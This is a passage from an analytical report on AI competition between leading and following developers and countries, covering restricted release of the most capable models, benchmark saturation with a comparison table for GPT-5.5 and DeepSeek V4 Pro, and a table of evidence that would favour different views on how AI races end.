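Public tests exclude some of the strongest models. Epoch AI warns that leading companies don't always release their most capable systems, so its estimate of how far open models lag is probably too low. The companies also increasingly restrict what they do release. Claude Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offers it only to organisations it has verified. GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in Firefox, and OpenAI limits it to approved security customers. Google gave cyber defenders first access to Gemini 4 Carbon, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026).

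Tests also stop distinguishing between models when the best ones answer nearly every question correctly. CAISI's results for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro show how much the choice of test matters.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| High-school competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
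| Abstract puzzles, not public (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Rewriting programs in another language, not public (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

The two countries look level on mathematics, but the gap between them is largest on the harder tests, two of which aren't public. Developers can't easily train for a private test, and Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on such tests than closed ones do. Epoch AI also reviewed the quality of eight tests in October. It verified one, rated three as flawed, and lacked the information to judge the other four.

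Even a good overall score may not show who leads in the field that matters. GPT-6 Astra was two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall, but Fable 5.1 was three points ahead in software engineering. If AI research depends mostly on programming, the company in second place overall might have had the more important lead.

The same lag in months puts a follower more points behind when progress is faster. At 14 points a year, a follower four months behind trails by about 5 points. If progress were ten times as fast and the follower were still four months behind, it would trail by 47 points, more than the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. By Kokotajlo's corrected argument, the lag should shrink as followers speed up too, unless something they need to do, such as building data centres, takes a fixed time.

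### What evidence would favour each view

The main views about how AI races end make different predictions about the next few years.

| View | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| One project pulls away from everyone | Its lead grows from weeks to many months, and scores rise much faster than 14 points a year without a matching rise in computing power | Rivals stay close even after AI does most of the leader's research |
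| A country outgrows its rivals | AI revenue pays for most new data centres, and the gaps in hardware and AI use keep widening | Customers abroad build their own data centres and keep most of the gains |
| Power stays spread | Followers outside the United States stay within a few months on private tests, including tests of research ability | Leaders stop selling their best models, and followers fall further behind |
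| Followers overtake by inventing something new | A developer with much less hardware takes first place and keeps it for longer than the leader needs to copy its method | Every major new method strengthens the companies that already lead |

The record fits the third view best among American companies and less well between countries. Followers in China have stayed within months of the leaders but haven't taken first place, and they trail most on the tests that are hardest to train for. The evidence against an intelligence explosion comes from a period when people still led most of the research, so it can't show what will happen when AI leads nearly all of it.

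Changes in the followers' lag would be the most useful thing to watch as the leaders automate more of their research. If Chinese developers were still five months behind when AI led 80% of the work at Anthropic or OpenAI, the importance of that lag would depend heavily on whether five months then brought 6 points of progress or 60. Outsiders could measure this only if the leading companies let them test the models they keep for internal use.
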